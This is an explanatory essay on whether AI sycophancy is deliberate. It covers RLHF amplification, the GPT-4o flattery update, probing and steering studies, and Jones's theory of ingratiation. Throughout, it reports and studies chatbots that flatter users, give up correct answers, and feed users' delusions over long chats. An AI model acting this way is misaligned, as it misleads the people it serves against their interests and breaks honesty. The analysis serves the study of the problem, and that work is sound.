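# Whether AI sycophancy becomes deliberate when models reason about their users

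## Sycophancy, reasoning models and the question of intent

In research on large language models, sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's own interests warrant. Suppose a user who has finished a first novel pastes the opening chapters into a chatbot and asks whether the book is ready for literary agents. The chapters are weak, with stiff dialogue and forty pages in which nothing happens. One chatbot immediately answers that the manuscript is gripping and that the user should start sending it out. Another first writes a few lines of reasoning, including that the user has put years into the book and seems to hope for encouragement, and then gives the same praise in almost the same words.

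The user is served equally badly either way. Still, many people would feel that the chatbot that wrote the remark had done something worse, more like deliberate flattery than a malfunction. The question is whether it did something different in kind or did the same thing and added a commentary. The answer matters in practice because a developer who mistakes a habit for a strategy, or the reverse, may try to correct the wrong thing.

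Sycophancy can do harm whether or not it is deliberate. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind number triples such as 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further triples. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Of those who talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no special instructions, 5.9% found it, compared with 29.5% of those who received even-number triples picked without regard to their guesses. The ordinary chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted what participants already believed, and they grew more confident but no more likely to find the rule. This result can be explained without assuming that GPT-5.1 wanted to please anyone.

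### What the word covers

The everyday meaning of "sycophancy" includes a motive. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, starts from dictionary definitions, which describe insincere praise of the powerful out of self-interest. Early writing on AI safety often kept that motive. Most experimenters have since dropped it because they can observe what a model writes but usually not its goals. The review likewise treats sycophancy as a pattern in outputs.

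Some research still uses the older sense of sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction or resistance. Defining sycophancy as seeking approval assumes an answer to the question about the two chatbots, whereas defining it by what the context calls for leaves that question open.

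Researchers commonly distinguish two forms of sycophancy. Factual sycophancy is giving up a correct answer for a wrong one that the user has suggested. Sharma and colleagues produced it by adding a sentence to trivia questions that tentatively proposed a wrong answer on the user's behalf. This cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Meta's Llama 2 the worst affected of five assistants. Social sycophancy is affirming a user's feelings, actions or framing when the situation calls for a frank assessment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side of the story. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those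 about spirituality.

The novel draft belongs with the social form, and there is no answer key for a novel. In the closest experiment, Sharma and colleagues asked the same five assistants to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematics problems. They first collected feedback on each text with no hint about the user's feelings. Then they asked again about the same text, adding that the user had written it or really liked it, or that the user disliked it or had not written it, and had GPT-4 judge whether the new feedback was more positive than the old. Feedback was more positive when the user claimed to have written the text or to like it, and less positive when the user disliked it. None of those 2023 assistants was a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, so this kind of flattery does not require a written remark about the user's hopes.

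Only one of the 70 papers in the review by Ye and colleagues covers the quieter kind of sycophancy, in which a model lowers its standards or defers, while 44 cover open capitulation on checkable claims and 12 cover open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. Findings about one kind of sycophancy may not apply to another. SycEval, which tests models with factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which measures social sycophancy, ranks Gemini as the least. In a survey of 106 experts by Ye and colleagues, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts differed widely on which behaviours count as sycophancy.

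### How training rewards approval

In the same survey, 88.7% of the experts agreed that the main cause of sycophancy, such as praise for a weak manuscript, is learning from human preferences. This is a form of approval training, which rewards a model for answers that people, or models of people, rate highly.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages of training for ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it on examples of good responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One common signal is the score from a preference model, a second model that learns to score responses from people's choices of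 the better response in a pair.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to agreement. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of approval training.) If training maximises reward while penalising drift from the original model, the ideal result is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

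where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes. Agreement with users' false beliefs then rises exactly when, among the responses the original model would give, agreeing goes together with a high value of $e^{\beta r}$. Under light pressure the condition is simpler still: agreeing responses must earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

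Training can amplify a slight bias among raters. Suppose raters prefer praise to candour about a weak draft in 55 comparisons out of 100. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning such choices into scores, gives praise a reward about 0.2 higher than candour. If the original model praised weak drafts half the time, training with $\beta = 5$ would raise that to 73%, and $\beta = 10$ to 88%. A model that almost never praised weak drafts before training would barely change, because training would have little to amplify.

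The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. In a longer account, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy.

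The same account describes the updated model as having "aimed to please the user", but mentions no aim anywhere else. It explains the model's behavior entirely by reward signals and their weights, and the explanation would be the same without that phrase.

The newest evidence suggests that human raters favour agreement less strongly than is usually assumed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the responses in three collections of human comparisons for how far they validated the user. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less validating response from the share in which they preferred the more validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworker data), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public site) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (annotators in five countries). Ties were the most common outcome in all three,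 and much of the preference for validation appeared where the user was right. The results differed in the cases that matter most. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, raters favoured validation by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

This weakens the claim that people in general reward flattery, but it doesn't undermine the amplification result. Strong training can amplify even a slight preference for flattery, though whether that preference exists depends on whose judgments the developer collects and on what topics. Approval training favours responses that win approval but doesn't determine how a model comes to produce them. The model could learn a crude habit, such as using warm words whenever someone writes "my novel", or it could acquire some ability to work out what each user would like to hear.

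### Reasoning models and their traces

Reasoning models make the second possibility look more concrete. An ordinary chatbot begins its answer with the first word it produces. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace. It learns to do this through further training, much of it on problems with checkable answers. Some developers show users the trace, while others show a summary or withhold it.

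A language model produces text a piece at a time, using everything it has written so far as input for the next piece. If it writes in its trace that the user seems to hope for encouragement, that remark can influence its verdict on the novel. But the model might have praised the draft whatever the trace contained, and other influences on the answer may never appear there. The remark is therefore evidence about how the praise arose, roughly comparable to a person's own account of why they did something.

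### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from those numbers, such as whether the user's claim is false. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can try steering, in which they add a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes and see whether the behaviour grows stronger or weaker.

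Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used such directions to test whether sycophancy has a single source. They built prompts in which a user makes a simple claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, and kept only items the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. They compared three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user excessively. They defined each behaviour's direction as the difference between the model's average activations on examples that showed the behaviour and on examples that did not.

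In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the activation directions for true agreement (agreeing with a user who is right) and false agreement (agreeing with a user who is wrong) were almost identical. Their cosine similarity was about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07. The model's activations therefore distinguish the two kinds of agreement, even though they can look alike in the text. Praise had a separate direction at every layer. Steering experiments supported this separation. Pushing activations along the false-agreement direction changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the most affected of the other behaviours changed by about one point.

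The evidence is stronger for agreement than for praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues confirmed the agreement results on two outside benchmarks, one of them made up of longer conversations. They had no natural test of praise, and their praise examples were compliments added to short factual answers, which are quite different from a glowing verdict on a manuscript. The finding does rule out treating sycophancy as a single mechanism inside the model. It doesn't establish intent, since a model can detect that a claim is false and still endorse it for many reasons, or for nothing that counts as a reason.

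*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) helps show how a model might agree with a user without forming any picture of them. In three models of modest size, the paper traces a user's stated opinion to a limited set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Disabling those heads removed much of the agreement and left accuracy largely intact.

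### The argument in five steps

The case for calling the reasoning chatbot's praise deliberate, and for treating it accordingly, needs all of the following.

1. The model infers what the user hopes to hear.
2. That inference causes the answer.
3. The model gives the answer for the sake of approval.
4. Sycophancy given for that reason behaves differently from reflexive agreement, which a cue in the prompt sets off without any inference about what the user wants.
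5. It therefore needs different remedies.

Each step can fail on its own, though people who read a trace like the one about the novel tend to go straight from step 1 to step 3. The chatbot may correctly infer that the writer wants encouragement but praise the novel because of something else, such as the words "my novel". In that case step 2 is false, and the remark in the trace did not affect the praise.

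Steps 1 and 2 can also hold while step 3 fails. A chatbot might conclude that the writer is fragile and needs reassurance more than notes on dialogue, and praise the book for that reason. The inference produces the praise, but the praise is a misguided attempt to help. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, propose a similar explanation for social sycophancy, that models underestimate how often people who ask for advice want information rather than comfort. Ingratiation is pleasing someone to win their favour while leaving that aim unstated. To be ingratiating, the chatbot must praise the book in order to win the writer's approval, so it would no longer prefer to praise the book if some other answer were guaranteed to win the same approval.

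The conclusion of step 5 could be true even if step 3 were false. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that false agreement and praise are represented along separate directions inside a model. If so, a fix for one may leave the other unchanged, whether or not the model intends anything. A difference in remedies therefore supports the argument only if it comes from the aim of winning approval, and not just from the difference between one sycophantic behaviour and another.

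## Reflexive agreement, misreading and ingratiation told apart

Comparison with systems that lack the aim of winning approval makes it easier to see what that aim adds to sycophancy. Four hypothetical chatbots each receive the weak opening chapters and a message from the writer, who mentions having spent years on "my novel" and asks whether it is ready for agents. Three praise the draft.

### Four chatbots and one weak draft

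In the reflexive chatbot, the phrase "my novel" sets off the praise, and nothing in the process represents what this writer hopes for.

The misreading chatbot does infer something about the writer. It takes the years of work and the hesitant question as signs that the writer is close to giving up and needs reassurance. This is wrong because the writer would benefit far more from hearing about the stiff dialogue before dozens of agents turn the book down. Cheng and colleagues propose this kind of mistake as a source of social sycophancy.

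The ingratiating chatbot infers that the writer hopes for a yes, and it praises the book so that the writer will think well of the chatbot.

The tactful chatbot infers the same thing about the writer as the ingratiating one. It says that finishing a novel is an achievement, that these chapters are not ready for agents, and that the story seems to begin around page forty-one. It also offers to rework a scene of dialogue. The inference affects the order and tone of the reply, but the chatbot would give the same verdict on a stranger's manuscript.

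Three of the four chatbots therefore model the user, and one of those three gives a good answer. All three reasoning traces could contain the same remark, that the user "seems to hope for encouragement".

The line between a reflexive chatbot and one that misreads its user isn't sharp. An inference as crude as "wrote a novel, so wants praise" is hardly more than a response to a cue. One difference is that other evidence can overturn an inference. If the writer adds that friends have already given enough compliments, a chatbot that is inferring what the writer wants should change its answer, but the words "my novel" can still trigger a reflexive one. A model may also have both the habit and the inference, each making praise a little more likely. The four cases are best read as descriptions of how a particular answer came about, and the same model could fit different cases at different times.

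### Jones's definition of ingratiation

The psychological study of ingratiation goes back largely to the American social psychologist Edward E. Jones and his 1964 book *Ingratiation*. Jones defined it as strategic behaviour "illicitly designed to influence" a particular person into finding one's qualities attractive. The three main tactics he listed were flattering the other person, conforming to their opinions, and presenting oneself in a good light. The first two closely resemble what researchers now measure in chatbots. But using these tactics is not enough to meet Jones's definition, and a language model could meet some parts of it more easily than others.

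Strategic behaviour is behaviour chosen for what it will bring. Tulips (1977), in *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*, sets out Jones's account of when people ingratiate. It depends on how much they want the benefit, how likely the tactic is to work, what they stand to lose if it fails, and how legitimate it seems to them. Tulips argues that legitimacy is not a separate factor, since moral qualms simply make the prize worth less. As a rough inequality, a person ingratiates when

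$$q\,(V - c) > (1 - q)\,L$$

where $q$ is the chance of success, $V$ the value of the benefit, $c$ the moral cost of getting it this way and $L$ the loss if the attempt meets with disapproval. Suppose an employee values a promotion at 10, the discomfort of flattering the boss at 2 and a rebuff at 9. With a 60% chance of success the left side is 4.8 and the right side 3.6, so the employee flatters. At 50% the figures are 4 and 4.5, and the employee keeps quiet.

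A language model could be strategic in this sense if it gave more praise when praise was likely to achieve more, even if it did no explicit calculation and felt no desire. The reflexive chatbot doesn't meet this condition because the likely effect of its praise has no influence on its answer. A history of approval training doesn't settle whether a model is strategic, since a habit that once earned high ratings can continue without any link to them, just as someone raised to call every meal delicious isn't trying to gain anything by saying so.

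The word "illicitly" excludes much ordinary behaviour. Jones also gave a broader definition, covering all social behaviour meant to make a person more attractive to someone else, but he recognised that it was too wide, since it would include putting on a clean shirt for a first date. Ingratiation in the narrower sense exploits an unspoken agreement. Tulips explains this partly through the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described conversation as an arrangement in which people protect one another's dignity. The ingratiator appears to keep to the arrangement while seeking a later advantage. Another version draws on George Homans, who treated social life as exchange and held that people expect rewards in proportion to what they put in. A student who exaggerates how much pressure they were under when writing an essay is trying to get more than a fair return.

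A writer who asks whether a draft is ready has a similar understanding with the chatbot that the verdict will depend on the draft. All three flattering chatbots in effect break this understanding. The ingratiating chatbot also relies on it, because the praise pleases the writer only as long as the writer takes it for a real assessment. A model could satisfy this part of the definition without any sense of wrongdoing. Jones thought that people, too, can often convince themselves that they are not ingratiating, and that they sometimes feel quite justified, as a captive might when flattering a captor to stay alive. A visible reasoning trace complicates this part of the definition, since it can show the writer that the chatbot is about to say something because it will please, which leaves little of the aim hidden.

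In Jones's definition of ingratiation, the hardest condition for a model to meet is the aim of making oneself attractive. Approval training rewards responses, and a rater who prefers one reply to another may have no opinion of the model that wrote them. A system that pursued high ratings could therefore seek approval for its answers without seeking to be liked, just as a student may write what an examiner enjoys reading without caring what the examiner thinks of the student. To be ingratiating in Jones's full sense, a model would need to represent itself as something users can like or dislike, and it would have to praise users in order to be liked. This is possible in principle, since chatbots have names and manners and some users become attached to them, but praise alone is no evidence that a model is ingratiating in this sense.

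For Jones, being liked was usually a means to something else, such as a job or a loan. A chatbot's parameters do not normally change during a conversation, so a pleased user has little to give it at the time. This need not rule out ingratiation, because Jones also recognised a form that seeks respect or approval for its own sake. The looser sense of ingratiation, pleasing someone to win their favour, avoids this problem by counting approval of the answer as well as liking for the model.

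Finally, ingratiation is directed at a particular person. Tulips describes a study in which Jones and two colleagues asked men in a naval training programme to get on well with someone of higher or lower rank. The junior men described themselves more modestly than a comparison group on qualities they considered important, which by implication raised the senior man's standing. The senior men also became more modest, but mostly about qualities that did not matter to their position. Both groups adapted to the other person. A chatbot that calls everybody's manuscript gripping does not adapt to the user, however much approval training it has had. Language models can easily meet this condition, though, because they can often learn a good deal about the user from the conversation.

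### Two distinctions inside "reflex or deliberate"

People who ask whether sycophancy is reflexive or deliberate are usually asking two questions, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. The first is whether the process runs automatically or explicitly, in steps that someone could write down or report. The second is whether it serves the aim of winning favour.

Flattery can serve an aim even when it is automatic. A saleswoman who has flattered buyers for twenty years may no longer think about it, yet she compliments buyers and never the people who clean the showroom, and she stops when a buyer retires. A person can also think explicitly about how a listener will react without wanting anything from them, as when a novelist's friend lies awake working out how the novelist will take the news about a draft and which sentence to open with.

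| | Seeks favour | Does not seek favour |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | A job candidate works out which of the interviewer's opinions to echo | A considerate friend thinks through what the novelist hopes to hear, then gives a frank opinion kindly |
| Automatic | A practised flatterer compliments buyers without a thought | A guest says "delicious" at every table out of habit |

The reflexive chatbot is like the guest, and the tactful chatbot is like the friend, at least when it spells out its reasoning. The misreading chatbot does not seek favour either, whether it misjudges the writer in a written trace or in a single unwritten step. The ingratiating chatbot seeks favour in both cases.

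A reasoning trace that mentions the user's hopes is therefore evidence of some explicit audience modelling. That puts the answer in the upper row of the table, but whether it is ingratiating depends on the column. A chatbot that answers immediately, with no trace, could still be seeking favour, as the saleswoman is.

The saleswoman's compliments can be automatic and still serve a present aim, not just the one she had when she acquired the habit, because they still depend on who can buy. If she retired and went on complimenting strangers at bus stops, the habit would no longer serve its purpose and she would belong with the guest. Research on memory gives some support for separating whether behaviour is automatic from whether it serves an aim. Wagner and Echterhoff note that people can influence one another's memories "without any intention or explicit awareness", and argue that the resulting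 biases often still reflect the needs and motives of the people involved.

### How speakers adapt to listeners

People normally adapt how they speak to their listener, which psychologists call audience design or audience tuning. A local giving directions mentions "the old post office" to a neighbour and a street name to a tourist. According to *The Audience-Tuning Effect of Negative Stereotypes in Communication*, this can make a message easier to understand and more persuasive. It becomes sycophancy when the speaker also changes the judgement they give to suit the listener.

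In practice, speakers slide from one to the other fairly easily. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, give the example of a professor who describes a new student's behaviour more favourably to a colleague who likes the student. In the classic experiment, by Higgins and Rholes (1978), participants read a short essay about a man whose behaviour could be read kindly or unkindly. In one passage of the type used in this research, a man has few contacts outside business and feels no need to rely on anyone, which could make him independent or aloof. Participants then had to describe the man, without naming him, to a listener who would try to identify him. They also learned whether the listener liked or disliked him.

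The participants' descriptions followed the listener's attitude. When they later tried to recall the original essay, their recollections leaned the same way, even when the first recall test came two weeks afterwards. Higgins and Rholes also tested people who knew the listener's attitude and expected to write a description but never wrote one. Their memories showed no such bias, so knowing the listener's attitude changed what people remembered only if they had also written a description tuned to it.

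Flattery that starts deliberately can therefore end in sincere belief. A speaker may describe a man as "independent" to suit the listener and, two weeks later, honestly remember him that way. Sincerity is thus poor evidence that the flattery began without an aim. Some people may even try to become sincere as a strategy. The Psychologist describes a prediction by James Westphal and Guy Shani that people hoping for a seat on a company board would do better if they first thought about what they had in common with the director they wanted to win over, so that their liking became real.

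People don't always come to believe what they say to suit a listener, which matters particularly for ingratiation. In their 2005 experiments, Echterhoff and colleagues found that speakers' memories were biased when the listener identified the man from the description, but not when the listener failed to identify him or came from an outside group. Trust seemed to explain the difference, since people's memories followed their own descriptions more closely when they trusted the listener's judgment of others. The paper also cites an experiment by Todorov (2002) in which some participants were explicitly told to match the listener's view. Their memories still shifted, but their opinion of the man did not.

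Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), in *Shared Reality*, explain such results by the speaker's motives. They argue that people come to share a listener's view when they are trying to understand something or to feel connected to the listener, but not when they have other goals, such as ingratiation. They report that speakers who tuned their descriptions for these other goals did not show the same changes in memory. If this is right, someone who adapts a verdict out of respect for the listener's opinion is more likely to end up believing it than someone who does so to get a promotion. However, participants in these studies started with no view of the man. Someone who already thinks a novel is weak may be harder to persuade, even by their own words.

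Chatbots are only loosely comparable. Once a chatbot has praised the chapters, its praise becomes part of the input for later replies, so a second favourable verdict could be based partly on the first. But the chapters usually remain in the input too, so the chatbot can go back to the forty idle pages, whereas Higgins and Rholes's participants had to reconstruct the essay from memory.

### Modes of sycophancy inside a model

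If pleasing users for different reasons involves different processes, the differences might be visible in a model's activations. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for these differences in Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. They proposed three modes of sycophancy: passive affiliative (agreeing out of warmth and a wish for harmony), strategic ingratiation (agreeing to gain approval and social reward) and defensive conflict-avoidant (agreeing for fear of the consequences of disagreement).

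The researchers produced each mode by telling the model to play a character. The ingratiating character, for example, was charming, adaptable and willing to shift position for recognition or opportunity. Each character, along with a neutral one, responded to the same 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a respected doctor praising a patient who has unspoken doubts about her treatment. For every situation, the researchers subtracted the activations under the neutral character from those under each sycophantic one, leaving only the shift that the character caused.

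Probes separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward, but the replies themselves were much harder to tell apart. GPT-4o-mini classified replies by which of five characters had written them, the fifth being anti-sycophantic, and was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It correctly identified 72% of the ingratiating replies, which contained more flattery, but only 18.7% of the conflict-avoidant ones.

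The probe could have separated the characters perfectly just by detecting which instruction the model had been given, because each character came from a different instruction. Jain and colleagues therefore wrote 80 further scenarios without characters, and a new probe still sorted the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. However, each mode had its own kind of scenario. The warmth scenarios involved a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, the ingratiation scenarios offered a chance of promotion or recognition, and the conflict avoidance scenarios carried a threat of anger or retaliation, so the probe may have been detecting the situation rather than the mode. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not claim that the modes are psychologically real.

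In a stricter test, the probe was trained on the characters and applied to the scenarios without them. After a correction for the overall shift caused by the role-play prompt, accuracy was 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22, against 33.3% for guessing. What the probe learned therefore carried over to some extent, though least well for ingratiation. Adding a few ingratiation directions to a neutral run was enough to reproduce about 98% of the shift toward ingratiating behaviour. Removing such directions from an ingratiating run had less than 7% of the effect of blanking out the whole layer, so the behaviour does not depend on them.

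The three modes do not match the distinctions between the chatbots, because all three concern what the other person will think or feel. The instructions describe the warm character as seeking "reassurance and approval from others", and the conflict-avoidant character gives way because it fears disapproval, which Jones would have counted as a protective form of ingratiation. All three modes therefore belong largely in the column for seeking favour. None corresponds to a reaction to a cue or to a mistaken belief that reassurance would help, and none separates explicit from automatic processing. The study divides pleasing people for a social purpose more finely than Jones's definition does, but it does not test whether ordinary sycophancy has a social purpose.

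This weakens the paper's most striking conclusion, that training on human preferences leaves models more conflict-avoidant than approval-seeking. Jain and colleagues infer this from the neutral character's activations, which were closer to the conflict-avoidant mode than to either of the others in 84.7% of the situations. But all three modes were social motives, so a model that only responded to cues would still have been closest to one of them. The conflict-avoidant instructions also moved the activations only slightly away from the neutral ones, which would put the two close together whatever the reason. The wording of the neutral character's replies was closest to the ingratiating mode in 54.2% of cases. A better comparison would include a character who honestly believes that people need reassurance, as well as prompts that contain a cue such as "my novel" but nothing from which to infer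 what the user hopes to hear.

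## What models infer about their users

The first step of the argument requires only that a chatbot praising the weak novel has inferred, even crudely, that the writer hopes for praise. Whether it has is hard to tell, because an anxious novelist's message contains both the evidence for that inference and the cues that could trigger praise without it.

Language models can at least track what someone else believes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, short stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in another. Probes on a small group of attention heads predicted whether Noor believed a statement about the milk with more than 80% accuracy, while most heads did no better than chance. Steering the model along a direction from such probes raised its accuracy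 on questions about mistaken characters from 33% to 66%, though its accuracy on characters who were right fell from 95% to 85%. The model therefore seems to use this information as well as hold it. But the stories state everything a reader needs to work out what Noor believes, whereas a novelist asking a model for feedback rarely says which answer they hope to hear.

### Asking models what the user wants

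Cheng and colleagues asked models to describe their three likeliest "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each, before replying to a message. One user admitted to parking in reserved spaces at supermarkets and asked whether this was really so bad. According to GPT-4o, the user was annoyed by the number of reserved spaces (0.5), wanted justification despite suspecting they were wrong (0.3), or was rebelling against social rules (0.2).

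The messages came from six collections. Three suit the study of social sycophancy: requests for personal advice, accounts of conflicts with other people, and posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. From the forum, Cheng and colleagues used only posts by people who were in the wrong. The other three collections were trivia questions, many with the user's guess; questions about cancer that rest on a false belief; and WildChat, a record of ordinary chatbot use.

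The most frequent word pair in the models' descriptions was "seeking validation" in all three social collections, where it appeared in 12% to 16% of outputs. On the Reddit posts, GPT-4o used it in 28% of outputs and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 27%. The most common pairs included "seeking confirmation" for trivia questions and "creative writing" for WildChat.

Free descriptions are hard to compare, so Cheng and colleagues also asked the models for scores between 0 and 1 on nine dimensions. Five come from a psychological classification of the support people seek: emotional support, companionship, belonging, information and guidance, and practical help. The other four are whether the user wants validation, is in the right, knows more about the situation than the model, and wants an objective view. They predicted that higher scores for information, practical help and objectivity would accompany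 less sycophancy, and higher scores on the other six would accompany more.

The average score for wanting validation was 0.73 on the Reddit posts and 0.21 on WildChat. The same Reddit posts scored 0.76 for wanting information and guidance. On the advice requests, information scored 0.83 and validation 0.62. These scores don't fit well with the hypothesis that models underestimate how often people want information, since the models did recognise that wish. If they made a mistake, they either misjudged how much reassurance people also wanted or prioritised the wrong wish in the reply.

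On the trivia questions, the average score for wanting validation was 0.16 when the user offered no guess and 0.49 when the user guessed wrong. A wrong guess also lowered the score for being right from 0.42 to 0.25. When asked, models could therefore report both that a user wanted confirmation and that the user was probably mistaken. Deliberate flattery requires both pieces of information, but so does correcting the user gently.

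Human annotators rated 90 of the messages on the same nine dimensions. Their agreement with the three best models was moderate, at about 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So large models can give a plausible account of what a user wants when asked, but these ratings don't show whether they infer it unprompted.

### When the model writes its assumptions first

In these tests, the model wrote its assumptions and then its reply in a single output, so the reply could draw on the assumptions. This is the nearest thing to a direct experiment on explicit audience modelling. It resembles a reasoning trace in which a chatbot notes the novelist's hopes before giving a verdict, except that here the researchers required the note. Cheng and colleagues found that these replies were about as socially sycophantic as ordinary ones, or more so. Asking a model to state its assumptions could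 therefore raise sycophancy, though one might have hoped that a model would give franker advice after considering what its user needs.

It is less clear that the assumptions were responsible. The request mentions validation, sympathetic listening and affection, and a model that has just rated someone's need for affection might write more warmly regardless of the rating it gave. A control in which the model first wrote notes of the same length on something else, such as the merits of the user's plan, would help separate the two explanations.

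The model's written assumptions about its users correlated with how it replied. The researchers scored replies from 1 to 5 on three forms of social sycophancy: emotional validation, indirectness (hedged suggestions instead of clear statements) and framing (accepting the user's premise without challenge). Emotional validation had a correlation of 0.62 with the assumption that the user wanted emotional support, and framing had a correlation of 0.47 with the assumption that the user was right. Neither correlation establishes that the assumption shaped the reply. A message from somebody in tears would lead to both a high score for emotional need and a sympathetic answer, even if the score had no influence on the answer.

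Written assumptions can also build on one another. In 180 simulated conversations, the models' scores for how much the user wanted emotional support, companionship and belonging rose steadily from turn to turn, and rose faster when earlier scores stayed in the conversation history. The score for wanting validation did not follow this pattern and fell significantly for two of the three models. Cheng and colleagues also examined eight real transcripts from six people whose long chats had fed delusions and caused them severe psychological harm. Over these conversations, the assumptions expected to encourage sycophancy grew stronger for GPT-4o and Gemini but weaker for the larger of two Llama models.

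### Probes and steering

To look for these assumptions inside a model, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes on two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They averaged a layer's activations over the whole of the user's message and fitted

$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\bar{\mathbf{h}} + b$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation, $\hat{y}$ the predicted score for one assumption, $\mathbf{v}$ the direction along which that score varies and $b$ a constant. In the larger model, the probes explained 64% of the variation in scores on average, and 91% for emotional support.

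This is weaker evidence of an inference than it may seem, because the scores often came from a different model. The larger Llama's activations predicted GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores almost as well as they predicted its own. The smaller Llama's activations predicted the larger model's scores better than its own. The probes may therefore be detecting features of the message that would let any capable reader tell what the user wanted, even if Llama itself had not inferred it.

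To see whether the models used what the probes found, the researchers steered them, changing the activations to

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

with $\alpha$ between −4 and 4, where positive values strengthen the assumption and negative values weaken it. Each assumption had seven probes, because several models supplied scores for each Llama. The table counts the probes for which emotional validation rose or fell significantly as the assumption grew stronger.

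| Assumption about the user | Predicted effect on sycophancy | Emotional validation in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wants emotional support | More | Rose for 7 of 7 probes |
| Wants companionship | More | Rose for 7 |
| Wants belonging | More | Rose for 7 |
| Wants validation | More | Rose for 6 |
| Knows more than the model | More | Rose for 6, fell for 1 |
| Is in the right | More | Rose for 2 |
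| Wants information and guidance | Less | Fell for 7 |
| Wants practical help | Less | Rose for 2, fell for 2 |
| Wants an objective view | Less | No significant change |

These directions clearly influence how comforting a reply is, but comforting replies are not always sycophantic. Phrases such as "I am sorry to hear this" raise the emotional validation score, so the tactful chatbot would score points too. The framing score is closer to what matters for the novel, since it measures whether the reply questions what the user takes for granted. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support had no significant effect on framing with any of the seven probes. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information reduced accepted framing with six of them, although the changes were small. The assumption that the user was right had correlated with accepted framing, but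 strengthening it significantly increased accepted framing with only three probes.

Contrary to the prediction, steering toward the assumption that the user wanted an objective view made replies more hedged. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is perhaps because less objective replies are more opinionated and so more direct. The same steering also increased factual sycophancy on the trivia questions. Otherwise, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on the trivia and cancer questions. A better picture of the user can't give a model a right answer it doesn't know. Agreement with a stated answer may also arise mostly through the mechanism that Chen and colleagues traced through a few attention heads, which doesn't require a picture of the user.

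Cheng and colleagues use "assumptions" as shorthand and don't claim that these are beliefs. They also accept that a direction might capture some feature of language that merely accompanies an assumption. One of their checks supports this caution. If a direction represented the model's stated assumption, steering along it should also change the statement. Steering changed the statement as expected for 17 of 27 probes in the larger Llama and only 15 of 36 in the smaller. This suggests that, at least in these models, stated assumptions about the user are only loosely connected to what affects the reply.

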